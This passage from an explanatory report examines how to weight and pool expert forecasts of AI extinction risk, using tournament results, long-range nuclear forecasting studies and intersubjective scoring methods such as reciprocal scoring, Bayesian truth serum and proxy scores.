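Using all 38 questions as seed questions would give the two groups nearly equal weight, but using only the four AI outcomes would give the experts more weight, by an amount that depends on the scoring rule. The table treats each group as a single forecaster and pools the two groups' median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 (3% and 0.38%).

| Seeds and rule | Experts' weight | Pooled chance of extinction |
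|---|---|---|
| All 38 questions, groups treated as equal | 50% | 1.7% |
| Four AI outcomes, weights inversely proportional to Brier scores | 58% | 1.9% |
| Four AI outcomes, counted as one piece of evidence | 74% | 2.3% |
| Four AI outcomes, counted as independent | 98% | 3.0% |
| Seeds that favour superforecasters as much as the third row favours experts | 26% | 1.1% |

In the fourth row, each group's weight is proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to the four outcomes that occurred. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the four outcomes largely reflect one surprise, the pace of AI progress, so the third row uses the typical ratio for a single outcome, about 2.8 to 1.

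Seed questions about AI are the natural choice for an AI panel, and using them seems to favour the experts. However, these four mostly tested expectations about the pace of progress, and the groups' disagreement about extinction goes well beyond pace. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

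| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

These medians differ from the main results because fewer people answered the survey. The gap shrinks only from about ninefold to sixfold if we assume that AGI arrives. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once AGI exists, which benchmark scores don't measure.

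If the benchmarks showed that superforecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, the most direct remedy would be to ask them for new forecasts. Their answers suggest that these would move toward 1%. Transferring their weight to the experts would instead move the pooled answer toward the experts' view of what AGI would do, which the seed questions had not tested.

### What the lack of correlation shows

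The institute also compared individuals' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Weighting this panel by short-run accuracy would therefore barely change its average risk estimate. Suppose the estimates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the weights' standard deviation equaled their average. By the formula used earlier for the AI surveys, a correlation of 0.03 would move the pooled estimate by 0.3 points.

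This reasoning applies to weights that rise gradually with accuracy. Cooke's model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people, so the pooled estimate would depend almost entirely on their views. If accuracy is unrelated to the estimates, this is much like choosing one or two panel members at random.

The result is also less certain for other panels. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could have missed a weak relationship. The published correlations combine questions on all subjects. On the AI questions alone, accuracy might be related to higher estimates of AI risk, since the more worried group did better on them. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both have strong records, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged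 that the sample was very small.

One reason for the lack of correlation may be that worried and unworried people made similar short-run forecasts. A comment on the announcement quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range. They suggest that people seek evidence for their views more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. But someone could also, without contradiction, expect ordinary progress for a few years and serious danger only from much more capable systems. Under either explanation, near-term questions do little to help an analyst distinguish the two sides.

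The lack of correlation doesn't show whether people with good short-run records are better at judging long-run risk. Suppose three people with good records put the risk at 3%, 4% and 5%, and three with poor records put it at 0.5%, 4% and 7.5%. Both groups average 4%, so short-run accuracy is uncorrelated with the estimates. Which group is closer to the truth depends on the actual risk.

| True risk | Average error, good records | Average error, poor records |
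|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 16 points | 16 points |

Short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy in the first case but not in the second, although everyone gave the same answers in both cases. Even a century without a catastrophe would be too little evidence to settle the matter, so researchers would need the outcomes of many long-run questions.

Researchers could already check whether people with better records agree more closely with one another about long-run risk, as they do in the example. If they don't, their skill probably isn't helping much with the long-run question. Closer agreement may mean that they are closer to the truth or that they share a mistaken assumption.

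### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Few old long-range forecasts are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no range or probability, so it is unclear whether an error of 4% counts as a success.

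*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses old forecasts with explicit probabilities, which are rare. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All of these forecasts could be scored by 2022.

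The study classified people as specialists based on what they reported about themselves. In 1988, they said whether a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons. In 1997, they rated themselves from 1 to 5, with the top two ratings reserved for people who had written on the topic. The study is therefore also a long-range test of self-ratings tied to concrete work. The table shows average Brier scores.

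| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecasts had an unfair advantage, since Tetlock and colleagues calculated them from what happened. The nuclear specialists still beat them easily over 10 and 25 years. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, the specialists had given an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the others. For countries that didn't, they had given 9%, compared with 13%.

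The nuclear specialists were ahead after 5 years and still ahead after 25, while the border specialists had no advantage at any range. This is the best support for the premise that skill carries over to longer ranges. An analyst could have used the short-range scores to get some idea of where specialist knowledge would help later. With only the self-ratings, the analyst would have favoured the specialists on both topics.

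But the evidence is thin. There were only 15 nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, about slow changes that were neither very common nor extremely rare. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points and rounded very small probabilities down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, the XPT's medians of 0.38% and 3% for AI extinction would both round to zero.

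The study also compared simple averaging with a more elaborate method that tries to use differences in what forecasters know. With enough forecasters, the elaborate method did best over 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging was slightly ahead over 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters may disagree at short range because they have different information, and at long range mostly because of random error. If so, equal weights should become harder to beat at longer range.

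The forecasts of nuclear war are the closest parallel to AI catastrophe, since nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. The 1997 group gave these average probabilities:

| Forecasters | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists had better scores for the first 25 years, but the two groups' forecasts for the whole century were almost the same. As in the XPT, knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly change the long-run answer. Giving the specialists all the weight would lower the hundred-year estimate only from about 41% to 40%.

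General beliefs mattered more in longer-range forecasts. People who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of war, and the correlation strengthened from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. Testing near-term accuracy may do little to show whether such a belief is right.

The specialists' better record on nuclear war also depended on there being no war, because forecasters who give a rare disaster a low probability usually score better until it happens. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had a worse average Brier score than the others (0.85 compared with 0.73).

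### Whether to favour domain knowledge or forecasting skill

In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for weighting domain knowledge against forecasting skill. They note that no forecasts of AGI had come due, so nobody had a track record on that question. They also warn that someone who is well calibrated on precise short-range questions can be poorly calibrated on vague long-range ones. They consider specific predictions of AGI's arrival weak signals, and trends in computing power and investment much stronger ones.

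Their conclusion is sound for AGI and long-run risk, but it would be too strong for near-term questions, where the XPT gives some basis for comparison. The two kinds of expertise were about equally useful across all 38 questions, but domain experts did better on the four AI outcomes.

Some of the review's supporting evidence is weaker than its conclusion. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which rested on a spreadsheet error. It also takes the persistent disagreement between superforecasters and experts in the XPT as a sign that short-term skill may not transfer to long-run questions. That disagreement alone does not show this, because the group with better short-term skill might also have been right about the long run. The later finding that the two groups were equally accurate in the short run strengthens the argument. Their median estimates of extinction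 risk differed eightfold, so at least one must be far from the true risk. Good short-run accuracy is therefore not enough to ensure a good long-run estimate.

Another difficulty, according to the review, is that forecasts can affect what they predict. If a frightening forecast leads governments and companies to take precautions that prevent a catastrophe, the forecaster will look wrong even if the danger was real. Scoring long-run warnings fairly would require knowing what would have happened without them.

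### What the questions due in 2030 could add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The institute will then be able to check whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 were also most accurate over eight years, and whether people who forecast well over eight years have different views of long-run risk. It plans to make similar comparisons with forecasts for 2050.

Some of the questions, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will provide strong evidence only if the answer is "yes".

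| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Evidence if it happens | Evidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 9% | 9 to 1 for the experts | 1.09 to 1 for the superforecasters |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 to 1 for the experts | 1.003 to 1 for the superforecasters |

Questions about quantities will be more useful, because every answer gives some information. Examples are US spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and software's share of the US economy. These questions are still far removed from the question of extinction, but they cover AI's effects on society as well as its test scores, so they are closer to what the two groups disagree about.

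In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would divide the two sides. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. Such questions could reduce the disagreement by changing people's estimates instead of the weight each person is given.

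As with seed questions that share a cause, a forecaster could do well on AI questions for both 2025 and 2030 by consistently expecting fast progress, without having general forecasting skill. Comparing accuracy on AI up to 2025 with accuracy on other subjects in 2030 would be a better test of that skill.

If accuracy over three years clearly fails to predict accuracy over eight, there will be little reason to expect it to predict accuracy over 78. A positive result would support weighting somewhat, but it would be less informative, because accuracy over eight years should be easier to predict than accuracy over 78.

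## Scoring experts when no outcome is available

An analyst who can't wait until 2030 or 2100 for outcomes can score experts against one another. Researchers call these scores *intersubjective* because they measure how well one person's answers match or predict other people's. The scores are ready as soon as everyone has answered. By contrast, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions with known outcomes to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Intersubjective scores also work for questions whose answers will never be known, such as how many people would have died under a different policy, or what would have followed a conditional-tree event that never happened.

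### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict one another:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that have no contact.
2. Team members share evidence with each other, and each submits a forecast.
3. The organiser finds each team's median forecast.
4. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

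Suppose two teams of five estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Team | Forecasts | Median | Squared distances from the other team's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% | 4% | 4, 1, 1, 9, 289 |
| B | 0.5%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% | 3% | 12.25, 4, 1, 1, 16 |

The person who said 20% gets by far the worst score, although nobody knows whether 20% is right.

Experts' incentive to answer honestly depends on what they expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one of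 them always works carefully, and each expects careful work to lead the others to the same number.

Experts on AI risk have good reason to doubt the second condition, because four months of discussion in the XPT did not lead the two sides to agree.

In a more general model, Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters care about the truth (with strength α) and about the prize (with strength π). The best forecast to submit is then a weighted average:

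Forecast = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others' forecasts) ÷ (α + π)

Someone who believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to average 3%, and cares equally about telling the truth and winning the prize should submit 11.5%. If they care only about the prize, they should submit 3%. Honesty is the best strategy only for people who expect the others' average to match their own estimate.

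In the model, forecasters do expect this, because they start with no shared information and each person's own research is the best guide to everyone else's. A well-known published estimate breaks that assumption. Suppose everyone has read an estimate of 10%, one forecaster's own research points to 2%, and the two are equally reliable. The forecaster's honest answer is 6%. But the others have seen the estimate and not this forecaster's research, so the estimate predicts their answers better than it predicts the truth. If everyone reasons this way, the forecaster should submit 7.3% when truth and prize matter equally, and 10% when only the prize matters, in which case nobody's own research affects the result.

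Private information causes a similar problem. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team will probably find it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding an AI company's unreleased test results, so an employee who knows them would score better by ignoring them.

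### How reciprocal scoring performed

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the researchers awarded the prizes by lottery.

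| Median error score (lower is better) | Best estimates | Full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring therefore motivated people about as well as payment for accuracy, though it did slightly worse on full ranges. The experiment didn't test whether the people with the best reciprocal scores were the most accurate, which an analyst would need to know before using the scores as weights.

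A second study shows that separate teams can make the same mistake. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

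Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and 110,000 for 2021, when about 317,000 had died by the end of September. Anyone who had forecast 379,000 for 2020 would have been almost exactly right but received a very poor reciprocal score.

Most participants seem to have answered honestly anyway. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

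### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) can reward a minority. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

Score = ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ group's predicted share) + Σ actual shareₖ × ln(your predicted shareₖ ÷ actual shareₖ)

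The group's predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second part of the score is a penalty for predicting the shares badly, summed over all possible answers.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. On average, they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Because yes was more common than predicted, the first part of the score is higher for the minority who said yes, at ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, than for those who said no, at ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The second part is zero for an expert who predicted 30% and −0.03 for one who predicted 20%.

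Answering honestly is the best strategy if the group is large, everyone else is honest, and all participants started with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed. A person's own opinion is then evidence of what others think, so people who hold a view should give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the method is particularly accurate when the obvious answer is wrong. For example, many people might say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg can also predict the common mistake, so the correct answer is more popular than the group expects.

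Nobody has that sort of knowledge about an AI catastrophe in 2100. A view can also be surprisingly common for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If a panel recruits heavily from one movement and the other members don't realise it, the movement's opinions will earn high scores whether or not they are correct.

### Distance from the consensus

Proxy scores need only ordinary forecasts. The analyst replaces the unknown outcome with the group's consensus, c, and gives each expert's forecast, p, a penalty of (p − c)².

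The reasoning is simple if the consensus is the true probability. The event then happens with probability c, and a forecaster's expected Brier score is:

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term is the same for everyone, so the people closest to the consensus are also the most accurate on average. Random error in the consensus does little harm, because it adds the same amount to everyone's expected penalty, but a consistent bias can reverse the ranking. For example, if the consensus is 3%, a forecast of 1% gets a much better proxy score than one of 20%. But if the true probability is 15%, the 20% forecast has the better expected Brier score.

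If the analyst calculates proxy scores from answers that people gave for another purpose, nobody has a reason to move their forecasts toward the consensus.

### Evidence from questions with outcomes

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested several measures on 515 people who had forecast alone in the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions in half and compared each measure on one half with accuracy on the other. The tests and self-ratings cover about 400 of these people. The last column uses the same formula as the earlier comparisons of ratings and accuracy.

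| Measure | Size of correlation with accuracy on other questions | Chance of identifying the more accurate of two people |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 77% |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 | 70% |
| Proxy score, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 67% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

Proxy scores came surprisingly close to past accuracy without using any outcomes, but only past accuracy passed the 75% threshold for strongly unequal weights in the earlier four-expert example.

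People's self-ratings were very consistent but unrelated to their accuracy. Their ratings on one half of the questions correlated at 0.97 with their ratings on the other half.

Atanasov and Himmelstein review two other studies that found somewhat weaker results for proxy scores. In one, of two people, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. In the other, 175 people forecast 11 events, and proxy scores on about half of the events correlated at 0.44 with error on the rest. The scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones.

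All this evidence comes from questions that resolved fairly soon. The Good Judgment Project's questions lasted about three or four months on average, and its forecasters could see their accuracy scores and learn from them, which probably improved the consensus. Past accuracy also became a weaker guide over time, as forecasters' rankings correlated at only about 0.4 from one season to the next.

### Peer prediction in the XPT

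For questions about years after 2030, the XPT's organisers asked participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who disagreed with the majority could then state their real views without losing points, but the prize rewarded them for understanding other people's forecasts and gave no direct reward for improving their own.

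The Forecasting Research Institute reported that better predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar's summary gives the medians for AI risk by 2100:

| Event and group | Whole group | Top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
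| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |

Using only the top fifth of each group would cut the pooled estimate for extinction by about 90%, from 1.7% (an equal average of the two groups' medians) to 0.16%.

But the top fifth of experts was only five people. If 7 of the 29 experts gave 0.24% or less, five chosen at random would have a median that low about 7% of the time. The 16 top superforecasters also gave lower estimates than their group, so the direction of the effect is less likely to be luck, but its size is still very uncertain.

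Superforecasters got better peer-prediction scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect familiarity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall at predicting events.

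The link with low estimates may also come partly from people assuming that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues report in their paper on the tournament that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. Suppose a group's median is 3% and everyone guesses a number halfway between that and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 20% guesses 11.5%, which is 8.5 points too high. Someone whose own estimate is 0.1% guesses 1.55%, which is 1.45 points too low. A score based on distance in percentage points would therefore favour people with low estimates, even if they understand the group no better.

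Accuracy on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions barely correlated with estimates of long-run risk. If peer prediction correlated with those estimates only because it measures general forecasting skill, accuracy should have correlated with them too. Peer prediction probably also measures something else, such as familiarity with the group or having typical opinions.

### Peer prediction about digital minds

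Some questions about AI may never have an answer that everyone accepts. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that such a system will exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Even in 2100, people may disagree about whether one exists.

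Caviola and Saad also asked participants to predict the group's answers on when digital minds will arrive and how many members of the public will believe in them. They then tested whether accuracy on these predictions correlated with participants' own beliefs. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three on average, and if the tests were independent, it would produce four or more about a quarter of the time.

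Weighting this panel by peer prediction would therefore have changed most of its answers very little. But the survey could easily have missed weak relationships. With 67 people, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, and predictions on two topics are a very short test. As Caviola and Saad acknowledge, the survey probably attracted people who take digital minds unusually seriously. Predicting the group's opinions well may mostly require knowing that its members were unusual in this way.

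### Whether the scores reward conformity

These proxy scores can penalize people for being right before everyone else. In the XPT, superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to four AI achievements that all happened. Someone who gave each achievement 60% would have had a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.81 of someone who gave each 10%. A proxy score based on the superforecasters' consensus would have reversed that order, giving the first person a penalty of 0.25 and the second none.

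The usual reply is that the consensus is more often right than the people who disagree with it. In the XPT, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's. Most people with unusual forecasts are wrong, and an analyst without outcomes can't tell which ones are right.

Both points can be true, because it matters whether the consensus errs in the same direction each time. Let d be the difference between a person's forecast and the consensus, and b the difference between the consensus and the truth. The person's squared error is:

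(d + b)² = d² + 2db + b²

Proxy scores measure only d². On a varied set of questions, the consensus is too high on some and too low on others, so the middle term tends to cancel and the people closest to the consensus are the most accurate. If the consensus is too low every time, the middle term doesn't cancel, and people moderately above the consensus are more accurate than people who match it. The pace of AI progress can cause this kind of repeated error.

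Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that these scores may miss accurate people with unusual views. They suggest using the scores to find a small group whose combined forecast is about as good as a larger crowd's. Among people equally close to the consensus, those who made more confident first forecasts tended to be more accurate.

The scores should also come from questions other than the target. If three experts put the risk at 1%, 5% and 40%, and the analyst weights them by how close their estimates are to the median of 5%, the weights only move the pooled answer from the mean toward the median, which the analyst could have used directly. Scores from other questions can add new information about the experts.

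### Comparison with self-ratings and seed scores

| | Self-rating | Seed score | Intersubjective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | An expert's knowledge with their own idea of competence | Stated probabilities or ranges with outcomes | An expert's answers with the group's |
| When it is available | Immediately | When the seed answers are known | Once everyone has answered |
| Effect of an error the whole group shares | None | Can reveal it, if the seeds involve the same error | Usually favours people who share it |

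In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues describe intersubjective scores as a "silver standard" that researchers should trust only where the scores reduce noise or bias or help predict real outcomes. They recommend asking forecasters to predict both the outcome and other people's forecasts on every long-range question, so that researchers can eventually compare the two kinds of accuracy.

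An analyst who has seed questions can also use them to check whether the group's median is biased. If the median is too high about as often as it is too low, an expert's closeness to it is a reasonable sign of skill on similar questions. If the median is too low on nearly every question about AI, the analyst should not penalise experts for answering above it.
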